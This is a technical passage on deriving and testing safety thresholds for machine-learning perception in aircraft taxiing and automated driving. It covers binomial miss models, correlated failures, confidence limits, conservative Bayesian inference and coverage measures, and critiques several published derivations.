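The pilots are also watching for signs, so the safety assessment grades a malfunction of the alert as "minor", meaning that it slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work. Regulators accept a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour for minor failures. A fault tree, a diagram of how the failures of parts combine into a failure of the system, divides this probability among the hardware, the warning system and the sign detector. It allocates 4 in 10,000 per flight to failure to confirm a sign. A flight encounters two signs on average, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

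The network has to detect a sign from up to 85 metres away, and the aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second. At that speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. The component judges 12 images from this period and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, which need not be consecutive. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.

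Let p be the network's miss rate per image, and suppose that the misses are independent, so that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next any more likely. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution:

Pr(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12.

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. When p is 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047, and the other five terms bring the total to 0.00005.

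| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 in 10 million | 400 times better |
| 0.1 | 5 in 100,000 | 4 times better |
| 0.124 | 2 in 10,000 | Just meets it |
| 0.2 | 4 in 1,000 | 20 times worse |

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 (a recall of at least 0.9) and treats 0.124 as the highest miss rate the system can tolerate.

The allowed miss rate also depends on the confirmation rule. If 5 detections were enough, the network could miss about 17 percent of images, but only about 8 percent if 7 were required. Requiring fewer detections, however, makes it easier to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false alarms to later work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic. The allowed rate also depends on the formula. An earlier analysis of the same braking aid used a different distribution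 and allowed a miss rate of 19 percent with 5 detections. By the binomial formula, that combination would miss about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

### When one cause spoils every image

Twelve images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same scene, so glare that hides the sign in the first image will probably hide it in the last. In the extreme case, the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none. Its miss rate per image can still be 0.1, but the component then misses 1 sign in 10, which is 500 times the target.

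A less extreme detector can also fail. The low-sun detector described earlier missed 80 percent of sign images in low sun and about 2 percent elsewhere, for an average of 10 percent. Suppose 1 approach in 10 faces a low sun and misses are independent within each approach. The component then misses the sign in 98 percent of the low-sun approaches, or almost 10 percent of all approaches. The system can meet the target only if the network fails throughout fewer than 1 in 5,000 approaches, however good its average is.

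Real detectors do fail persistently. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. In one recording, a laser-based detector loses a car for three time steps, probably because the car is far away and its black surface absorbs the laser light. Suppose the tracker, which follows objects from one time step to the next, had given the car a 99.9 percent probability of existing and assumes that 5 percent of detections are missed. If it treats misses as independent, three in a row are so unlikely that the probability falls to 11 percent, whereas it falls only to 87.5 percent if the tracker assumes that misses tend to persist. Allowing for persistence improved tracking with all three detectors they tested.

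Other misses are brief. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video, calls a momentary loss "detector flicker". Its system keeps reporting a confirmed object for a few frames while it waits for the detector to find the object again. Waiting as long as 5 or 8 frames reduced accuracy, because the system went on reporting objects that were no longer there. Errors in practice therefore lie somewhere between independent and all-or-nothing, and developers have to measure how correlated they are.

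Adding a second network helps less than it would if the two networks' errors were independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, found that networks trained for the same visual task can make errors on the same inputs. Giving the networks different views of each object, up to five flat projections of a three-dimensional digit, reduced this overlap, but the errors were still far from independent.

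### Pai's defence of the independent model

Pai acknowledges that video images are not independent, but responds that the binomial formula only sets the requirements, which developers must verify on realistic, correlated data. Pai also argues that random failure lies between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and that a component verified to meet the requirements will therefore also meet the safety target.

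The requirement on the whole component limits missed signs to 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. A developer can check that limit on real approaches without assuming anything about how the misses cluster.

The defence fails for the requirement on the network, which limits the miss rate per image to 0.1. The all-or-nothing detector meets this limit exactly and still misses 500 times too many signs. Testing on correlated video would not expose the problem, because the average over images is the same whether the misses are scattered or bunched. The limit is also not strictly necessary. A detector that missed every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5, but it would detect each sign in 6 of the 12 images and so never miss a sign.

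Another of Pai's requirements limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows at most two misses. This seems to close the gap, but a network with independent misses at a rate of 0.1 would have three or more in about 11 percent of sets. If developers applied the limit to every set, they would reject the network that the other figures describe.

The figure of 0.1 is still useful as a design target, and a network that is far from it probably needs more work. But the safety claim must be based on the requirement per taxi operation. Checking that requirement takes data from many approaches to signs, and thousands of images from a few approaches are not enough.

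### From a car's failure rate to lane-detection scores

Shahbeigi and colleagues attempt a longer derivation in the York case study that supplied the requirement template described earlier. Their example is a car 1.8 metres wide that stays centred in a 3.7-metre motorway lane at 31 metres per second. A network finds the lane markings, a tracker estimates the car's sideways position, and a controller steers.

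| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | Have a sideways error above 0.66 metres for no more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate from earlier detections for no more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane-detection component | Go fewer than 94 frames in a row without a detection |
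| Model | Reach an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995 |
| Model | Keep the mean squared error of detected positions below 0.66 metres |

The upper levels are consistent with each other. The tracker can bridge gaps in the detections of up to 0.94 seconds, or 94 frames at 100 frames per second. The figures for the model are much harder to justify.

Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure when deriving the accuracy threshold. Failures that a certain input always causes are unacceptable however rare they are, so developers have to find and remove them. For failures that tend to persist, they assume that the chance of failure grows by a factor of 1.05 with each frame. They require the probability of failing for 143 frames to be below 6 in 10 billion, and conclude that the initial error rate must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy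 of at least 0.973. They then select a threshold of 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. They cite other safeguards in the system and the results of offline validation, but give no calculation to support the lower threshold.

Even the derived figure is doubtful. The paper leaves the full derivation to later work, but 0.027 is what the first factor must be if 143 factors, one per frame and each 5 percent larger than the one before, multiply to 6 in 10 billion. From the 76th frame on, these factors are greater than 1, and the last is about 27, so they can't be probabilities. Capping them at 1 would raise the permitted error rate to about 0.24. The units don't match either. At 100 frames per second, an hour contains about 2,500 stretches of 143 frames, so a probability of 6 in 10 billion for each stretch adds up to about 1.5 in a million per hour, some 300 times the limit for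 perception.

The recall and precision figures combine the 0.027 limit on total errors with a second limit, that the network may report no marking in at most 79.8 percent of frames. The second limit appears to treat frames as independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 in 10 billion. The derivation therefore assumes persistent failures in one step and independent failures in another. If a marking is always present, as it usually is on a motorway, a recall of 0.910 allows the network to miss it in 9 percent of frames, although total errors must stay below 2.7 percent. That recall is compatible with the error limit only if fewer than 30 percent of frames contain a marking.

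The limit on position error has the wrong unit, because the mean of squared distances is in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 square metres, the typical error could be 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows. A limit of 0.44 square metres would correspond to 0.66 metres, but the mean could still meet that limit despite a long run of large errors.

The case study does show which vehicle requirement each score is meant to serve. In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete methods for making that connection. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) calls the effect of perception errors on whole-system safety an unsolved problem. Developers could reuse the York structure but shouldn't reuse its numbers.

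### Weighting errors by consequence and duration

Accuracy and recall count every error equally, whatever its effect. Shahbeigi and colleagues point out that failing to detect a pedestrian on the pavement may pose a negligible risk, while missing one in the car's path could be catastrophic. A network could therefore improve its recall by detecting more people on distant pavements without making the car any safer.

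Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, count only the errors that can lead to a crash. For each dangerous situation, they multiply three probabilities:

Pr(crash) = Pr(situation) × Pr(harmful run of errors, given the situation) × Pr(crash, given both).

Their example is a stopped car ahead of an automated vehicle travelling at up to 40 kilometres per hour. A laser-based detector examines 10 frames per second, and the tracker loses the stopped car after 9 consecutive misses. Physical modelling and simulation show that, in the worst case, a 0.48-second interruption in braking (5 more frames) makes a collision unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses during an approach of at most 55 frames. Only misses of the stopped car count. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses this scenario and treats a missed car as hazardous only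 if it lies within a region of interest in the image.

Salay and colleagues then measured how often the detector missed the car ahead, added a margin for sampling error, and applied the binomial formula.

| Scene | Measured miss rate | Miss rate with margin | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.2 in 100,000 |
| Crowded | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.1 in 1,000 |

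The total, weighted by how common each type of scene is, comes to about 1 in 10,000 per approach. Crowded scenes had a slightly lower measured miss rate, but they account for almost 90 percent of the total because only 67 of the test frames were crowded, which made the margin very wide.

The final result is a crash probability of at most 2.2 in 10 million per frame, where each frame lasts a tenth of a second. Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres, so at full speed the vehicle approaches 80 stopped cars per hour. The limit then corresponds to one crash every 125 hours. This figure is deliberately pessimistic, since it treats every run of 14 misses as a crash and every intersection as having a stopped car. Still, the crash rate is about 800,000 times the hourly failure rate that the York study allows for its vehicle, so the method would need much tighter evidence to support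 a target that strict.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this reasonable when rain interferes with the sensor, but not when the cause is the reflectivity of the other car's surface, which stays the same from frame to frame. They note that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If 1 in 1,000 stopped cars were undetectable, the probability of a harmful run would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their combined figure. They suggest using different formulas for typical and unusual cars.

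How long a perception system goes without detecting an object can matter more than how often it detects the object. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) connected the driving software Apollo to a simulator and replaced its perception with a program that made errors of a chosen kind. In one test, the car followed another vehicle to a red light while the program hid that vehicle for varying lengths of time. Collisions became less common as the share of frames with a detection rose, but only up to about 75 percent. The length of the longest gap between detections had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

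The results differed for a pedestrian crossing the road. The program detected the pedestrian in every frame but often failed to recognise that it was the same person as before. The car therefore could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, and it failed to brake as the chance of losing track approached one half. Frequent short interruptions, which were fairly harmless behind another vehicle, were dangerous here. In a third test, with a pedestrian standing in the road, the car failed even with perfect perception, so no threshold for the detector could have made it safe. Piazzoni and colleagues designed the errors by hand, so the results show that the pattern of errors matters, but they do not show how often real detectors produce each pattern.

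A useful threshold has to specify the situation, the objects that matter in it and the longest tolerable gap in detection or tracking. For a vehicle ahead in the same lane, the threshold might limit how many consecutive frames the system can miss the vehicle in. For a pedestrian about to cross, it would also have to cover how long the system keeps track of the same person.

### Human perception as the baseline

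Some requirements are based on what people can see rather than on an accident rate. Berry's proposal, described earlier, takes acceptable recall and precision from human experts. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses people to set the range of conditions in which a vision system has to work. If a change to an image doesn't affect human decisions, it shouldn't affect the system's either.

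This gives two requirements. When images are changed within the range that people tolerate, the system's accuracy must be no lower than on the original images, and its answers must stay as consistent as they are under minimal changes. The second requirement can be checked without labels on the test images.

To find the range, Hu and colleagues showed images to about 2,000 people recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then chose between "car" and "not car". The experiment covered eight changes, including frost, blur, brightness and noise, and used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each change. Five people judged each image. The researchers used a standard measure of image quality to score every alteration from 0 (no visible loss) to 1. The limit is where human accuracy falls by a statistically significant amount. For photographs, it was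 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for blur, but only 0.48 for random changes of colour.

None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements at 95 percent confidence, though some came very close. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 99.5 to 99.1 percent with added noise, which was enough to fail. Another model, tested on small, low-resolution photographs, also failed when its accuracy fell from 99.4 to 91.3 percent after the contrast changed. The requirements don't measure whether either drop would matter in a car.

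The requirement also limits only how much accuracy the model loses, not how many errors it makes. In a worked example by Hu and colleagues, a model correctly classifies one of three original images and one third of the altered ones. Its 33 percent accuracy satisfies the requirement because the alterations did not lower it. People determine how much frost the test includes, but the accuracy the model must reach on frosted images depends on its own accuracy on clear ones.

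The human limit may be too lenient as well. Hu and colleagues limited viewing to 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with machines fair, but a driver usually has longer and sees the object move. With more time, people might recognise cars in images where the participants could not, which would widen the required range. The limit also depends on the size of the experiment. A larger experiment can detect a smaller drop in human accuracy, so it would tend to narrow the required range.

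Matching human perception can also be the wrong target. A driver who can hardly see through fog slows down, but the requirement doesn't apply once people can no longer recognise the object. An automated car that keeps its speed would need to detect obstacles in that fog, perhaps with radar, or recognise that it can't. The objection to Berry's thresholds also applies here, because equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal safety. Comparing whole vehicles would avoid this problem, but Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that directly proving better-than-human driving with statistics is nearly impossible because it would take so much labelled data.

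The human baseline is more useful for setting the conditions in a requirement than for setting the permitted failure rate. For the braking aid, engineers could measure how much fog or glare there can be before pilots fail to recognise a No Entry sign at 85 metres. The safety target would then require the component to miss no more than 2 signs in 10,000 in conditions up to that limit. The engineers would still have to decide what the aircraft should do in thicker fog.

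## Testing whether the threshold is met

The braking aid may miss at most 2 signs in 10,000, and its developers have to find out whether it stays within that limit. They can't test every possible approach to a sign, so they test some and infer how the aid would perform on the rest. No finite test can prove that the failure rate is below the limit, but a test can show that a component with a rate above the limit would probably have failed the test.

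### Tests without a failure

Let p be the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand, where a demand is one approach to a sign. If the true probability is p and the demands are independent, the component gets through n of them without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse component has an even smaller chance. The developers choose a small number α, often 0.05, and require that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

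For p = 0.0002 and α = 0.05, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.00020002, or 14,977.2. They therefore need 14,978 approaches without a miss, or about 7,500 flights at Pai's average of two signs per flight. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same answer.

Engineers describe the result as 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 in 10,000. This means a component with a rate above that limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The probability that this component's rate is below the limit also depends on how plausible that was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95 percent.

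The rule also rejects many components that meet the limit. One with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of passing. To pass nine times out of ten, a component needs a rate of about 7 in a million, almost 30 times lower than the limit.

### Tests with some failures

Developers can allow for a few failures by running a longer test. If they see k failures in n demands, the upper confidence limit is the value of p that solves

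Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from 0 to k.

At this value of p, a result at least as good as the one observed would occur with probability α. This limit is called the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, limit. For a two-sided 95 percent interval, 0.025 replaces α, and the lower limit is found in the same way by summing from k to n. When k is 0, the one-sided formula reduces to the failure-free rule.

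| Misses allowed | Approaches needed for a limit of 2 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14,978 |
| 1 | about 23,700 |
| 2 | about 31,500 |
| 5 | about 52,600 |

The developers have to choose the row before they start. If they extend the test after each miss until the results pass, a bad component has more than a 5 percent chance of acceptance. They also have to judge every outcome correctly, because the limit is so low that even a few labelling errors would outnumber the real misses.

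The same formula shows that a small test can establish little about the network's miss rate per image. The sign detector in the first example missed 10 of 100 sign images, which gives an exact interval of 4.9 to 17.6 percent. The system can tolerate a miss rate of at most 12.4 percent, which lies inside that interval, so the test doesn't settle whether the network is good enough. If the measured rate stayed the same, about 550 independent images would bring the one-sided upper limit below 12.4 percent.

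### Hoeffding's bound

Pai calculates the number of images with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over n independent samples is likely to stray from its true value:

Pr(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai sets the tolerance ε to 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the tolerable rate of 0.124, and sets δ to 0.001. The formula gives 7.6009 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 images.

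This figure is pessimistic, as Pai acknowledges, because the inequality holds for any distribution with fixed upper and lower limits. It has to cover the most variable case, in which the network misses half of the images. The number of misses varies much less when the miss rate is 0.1, and under the usual normal approximation to the binomial, only about 6,800 images are enough for the same ε and δ.

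The gap is far wider for rare failures. If no misses are observed, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound needs about 37 million approaches to support a limit of 2 in 10,000, while the exact rule needs 14,978. Developers should therefore use the exact rule for the component's safety requirement.

### Targets too strict to test

In the York study, the car's failure probability must not exceed 1 in 100 million per hour. Demonstrating this at 95 percent confidence takes about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, by the failure-free rule. A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years. Strictly speaking, any change to the software would restart the count.

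Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test aircraft software. If a system is allowed a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see one failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

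They also considered whether developers could extrapolate from a program's improvement after each repair. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

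Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs slowly. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that gets one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. But a flight control system gets ten or more inputs a second. Developers of the braking aid could replay recorded approaches quickly, but they would still have to collect thousands of different ones.

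Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If every failure rate seems equally likely before the test, then after n demands without a failure, the probability of surviving another n is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), which is barely more than one half when n is large. A long record of success therefore supports a prediction over a similar period, but not over one a thousand times longer.

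These arguments concern extreme targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. The braking aid's limit is also practical to test, since an airline fleet could make 7,500 flights in a few weeks. It is harder to establish whether those flights satisfy the assumptions behind the formula.

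### Correlated samples and reused tests

Pai's 26,393 images have to be independent, and images from the same approach are not. If the correlation between misses within an approach is ρ, then m images from that approach carry as much information about the miss rate as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 12 images and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 1.8. A test set of 26,393 images from about 2,200 approaches would then be worth about 4,060 independent images, and if the network always detected a sign in every image or in none, it would be worth just 2,200.

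Counting approaches instead of images removes this problem but leaves other sources of correlation. A thousand approaches at one airport in one week share the same signs, camera and weather. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for dependence with a model in which the chance of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed. An assessor can then state how confident they are that failures cluster.

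Using a test repeatedly also weakens it. Suppose developers build 20 versions of the component, each with a true failure rate exactly at the limit, and run a fresh failure-free test on each. Every version has a 5 percent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the developers keep the version that passes and report only its result, the stated 95 percent confidence is false.

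They can correct for this by dividing α by the number of versions. With α = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, each version needs 29,955 approaches without a miss, twice as many as before. The correction works even if all the versions share one test set, as long as the developers finalize all 20 versions before seeing any results.

If developers study the failures and retrain the network to remove them, they can't use the same test data to check whether it now meets the threshold, because the network may have learned only those particular cases. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be separate from the data used for learning. Retraining on the failures breaks that separation, so the next test needs new data.

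### Rare conditions

A test can easily miss a condition that matters. Suppose that 1 approach in 10,000 takes place in a kind of glare that always prevents the component from detecting the sign. This condition accounts for half of the permitted failure rate. A test of 14,978 approaches has a 22 percent chance of not including it.

Even when a condition occurs in the test, it may occur too few times to show how reliably the component handles it. If freezing fog affects 1 approach in 1,000, the test will contain about 15 such approaches. If the component succeeds on all 15, the developers can claim only that it misses fewer than 18 percent of signs in freezing fog. To show a miss rate below 2 in 10,000, they would need 14,978 approaches in freezing fog.

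One remedy is importance sampling, in which testers sample rare conditions more often than they occur and then correct for the excess. If they include fog 100 times as often as it occurs, each failure in fog counts as one hundredth of a failure. To make this correction, testers need to know how common fog is, and simulated fog has to affect the detector as real fog does. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such approaches typically need validated models or detailed data.

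### When the test mix differs from the operational profile

All of these formulas estimate the failure rate for the mix of conditions in the test. The requirement concerns the operational profile, the mix that occurs in use. In this invented example, developers test the braking aid on 200,000 approaches:

| Condition | Approaches tested | Misses | Miss rate | Share of test | Share at the new airport |
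|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary light | 180,000 | 9 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 90% | 70% |
| Low sun | 20,000 | 20 | 10 in 10,000 | 10% | 30% |

The test has 29 misses in total, a rate of 1.45 in 10,000. The exact upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 1.98 in 10,000, so the component passes. At the new airport, however, 30 percent of approaches face a low sun, and the expected rate is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.35 in 10,000.

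The component now fails by a wide margin. The estimated rate exceeds the limit wherever low sun makes up more than about 16 percent of approaches. The developers can recalculate the rate for each airport because they recorded the condition of each approach. If they had kept only the total, they could not have found the problem from their records.

Reweighting doesn't help with a condition that nobody recorded. It also assumes that the rate within each condition is the same from one place to another. Low sun may be much worse on a wet taxiway than on a dry one. The developers would then have to divide the condition further, which leaves fewer tests in each part.

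### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take this division much further and combine the operational profile with local robustness. They divide the input space into many small cells. If Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the chance that the model misclassifies a random input from that cell, the overall probability of misclassification is

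λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ, summed over all cells.

They estimate it in four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between data points with different labels, and make the cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. Estimate the probability of each cell from operational data, using a method that smooths the data points into a continuous distribution.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and count how many the model misclassifies. The right answer comes from labelled data in the cell. If there are none, it is the answer the model gives most often there. If labels within a cell conflict, every input in it counts as misclassified.
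4. Add up the weighted results, along with their uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, where they could examine every cell. The first dataset comes from a Siemens Mobility challenge and has 62,500 cells.

| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Average weighted by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
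| Sparse synthetic data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense synthetic data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens data, the model tends to make mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs are also most common, so weighting raises the estimate by more than half. The profile for the sparse data is nearly flat, and weighting makes little difference.

All the weighted estimates are lower than the ordinary test error, in one case by a factor of almost ten. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness. Another likely cause is the rule for cells without labels. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method counts that answer as correct and records no errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions.

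The published confidence limits are also too low. For the Siemens data, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002. The 97.5 percent upper limit should be about 0.88 percent by the paper's formula, but the table gives 0.49 percent. The calculation apparently used the variance in place of the standard deviation.

Images have far too many possible cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a short list of numbers, estimate the profile from the compressed data, and test robustness around a random sample of images. They ignore the errors in the estimated profile and in each robustness estimate because they assume that the sampling of images contributes most of the uncertainty.

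In one case study, a simulated underwater vehicle had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, reduced the estimated probability of misclassification. But when the same kind of training was used for a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs, the detector's average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. That loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in robustness, so choosing a detector by its robustness score alone could mean choosing the less reliable one.

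Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, reject this kind of evidence more broadly. They argue that robustness around individual points doesn't support a claim that a system is robust. Weighting by the profile and checking against the right label address part of this objection, but not the earlier point that small changes to pixels don't resemble fog.

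### What prior evidence can buy

Before a component's final test, assessors usually have some evidence about its reliability, such as simulations, proofs about parts of the system, or the record of similar products. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with the test results. It starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results come in. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and assessors can seldom justify a complete prior distribution.

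Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few statements about the prior and then assumes the worst prior consistent with them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use two in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The first is that, with probability θ, the failure rate meets an engineering goal ε that is stricter than the limit p. The second is that the rate can't be below some tiny value, because even a perfect program runs on hardware that can break.

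For a test without failures, they prove that the worst prior has only two possible rates. With probability θ the system only just meets the goal, and otherwise its rate is just above the limit. These two systems are as hard as possible to tell apart by testing. After n demands without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

(1 − ε)ⁿθ / [(1 − ε)ⁿθ + (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − θ)].

Suppose the engineering goal for the braking aid is 2 misses in 100,000, ten times better than the limit. Solving for 95 percent confidence gives the following figures:

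| Prior confidence in the goal | Approaches needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4,151 |
| 50% | 16,357 |
| 10% | 28,562 |

Compared with the classical 14,978, good prior evidence can thus shorten the test by almost three quarters, while weak evidence nearly doubles it. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for automated cars. To show that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. Conservative inference requires 69 million if the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than those drivers, but 476 million if the assessor is only 10 percent confident. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible.

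The test is shorter mainly because the assessor started with 90 percent confidence, which was already close to the required level. With 95 percent prior confidence, the formula requires no testing at all. Anyone who accepts the shorter test is therefore relying mainly on the prior evidence, and needs to examine how the assessor arrived at 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the confidence could come from a simple safety system without machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods.

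No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, ε, because the prior statements allow for every good system only just meeting it, and a failure-free test can't rule this out.

A single failure also greatly increases the mileage needed. If one death occurs, showing a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 1.15 billion miles when every rate seemed equally likely beforehand. Conservative inference requires 3.88 billion miles, even with 90 percent prior confidence, because it assumes the worst case. In that case, a good car would almost never cause a death, so a death is strong evidence that the car is not good.

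Evidence also loses value when conditions change. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles in one city and moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further miles. At 99 percent certainty, it needs about 19 million. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, which is more than it needed in the first city. The same figures apply to a new version of the software.

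Caution in one part of the calculation doesn't guarantee a cautious result. Zhao and colleagues show that the most pessimistic prior for one measure, such as the expected failure rate, can give an overly optimistic answer for another, such as the confidence that the rate is below a limit.

Salako and Muhammad extend Salako and Zhao's work to incomplete records. They consider a monitor that decides whether to let an automated car proceed, and whose failures can be misses or false alarms. Whether the log distinguishes between the two makes no difference while the monitor has no failures, but can make an enormous difference after one.

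Suppose the assessor believes only that the total failure rate can't be zero. A good monitor might then never raise a false alarm, so a single false alarm could rule out the monitor being good. In that worst case, confidence falls to zero and no later success can restore it. If the log records only "a failure", without its type, the same assessor can regain 95 percent confidence after a finite number of successes. The less informative log therefore leads to the more optimistic result, even though the assessor has used it conservatively.

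The remedy is to record the type of each failure and gather evidence for a minimum rate of each type. False alarms are hard to identify, however. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing happens, that doesn't show that braking was unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked, usually by simulation.

### Neuron coverage

Dong and colleagues distinguish between testing a system to assess how often it fails and testing it to find faults to repair. Testers looking for faults in ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of the program's statements that their tests have run. Tests will miss a bug in any statement they don't run. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the network runs almost the same code for every input.

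*DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei and colleagues, proposed neuron coverage instead. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold t for at least one input in the test set T:

coverage = (number of neurons n for which output(n, x) > t for some x in T) / (number of neurons).

The 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in MNIST reached 58 to 84 percent neuron coverage, depending on the network. *DeepXplore* presented neuron coverage as a much better guide than code coverage to how thorough a test is.

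Later measures are finer, and *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several. One divides each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs beyond that range, and a third counts the neurons that have been among the most active in their layer. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes measures based on pairs of neurons in adjacent layers.

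The analogy with code is weak. Running a statement in a program can expose a bug in that statement, but a neuron usually contributes to many outputs, both right and wrong, so activating it once reveals little. For the braking aid, a test set could activate every neuron with images taken at noon and never include a low sun.

Experimental evidence also counts against neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately increased neuron coverage when generating test sets. Higher coverage tended to produce tests that found fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured some output classes over others. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that coverage is also a poor guide to a network's robustness. Researchers still use coverage measures,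 for example in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025).

### Coverage of operating conditions

Developers can instead measure coverage of the conditions in which the system will operate. The York template does this by dividing the operational design domain into parts, and Pai requires developers to draw their data from a validated description of the domain. Salako and Muhammad assess a monitor separately in each "operational slice", such as dry daytime driving at signalled junctions in a city, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. Unlike an inactive neuron, a gap in this coverage shows developers what to test next.

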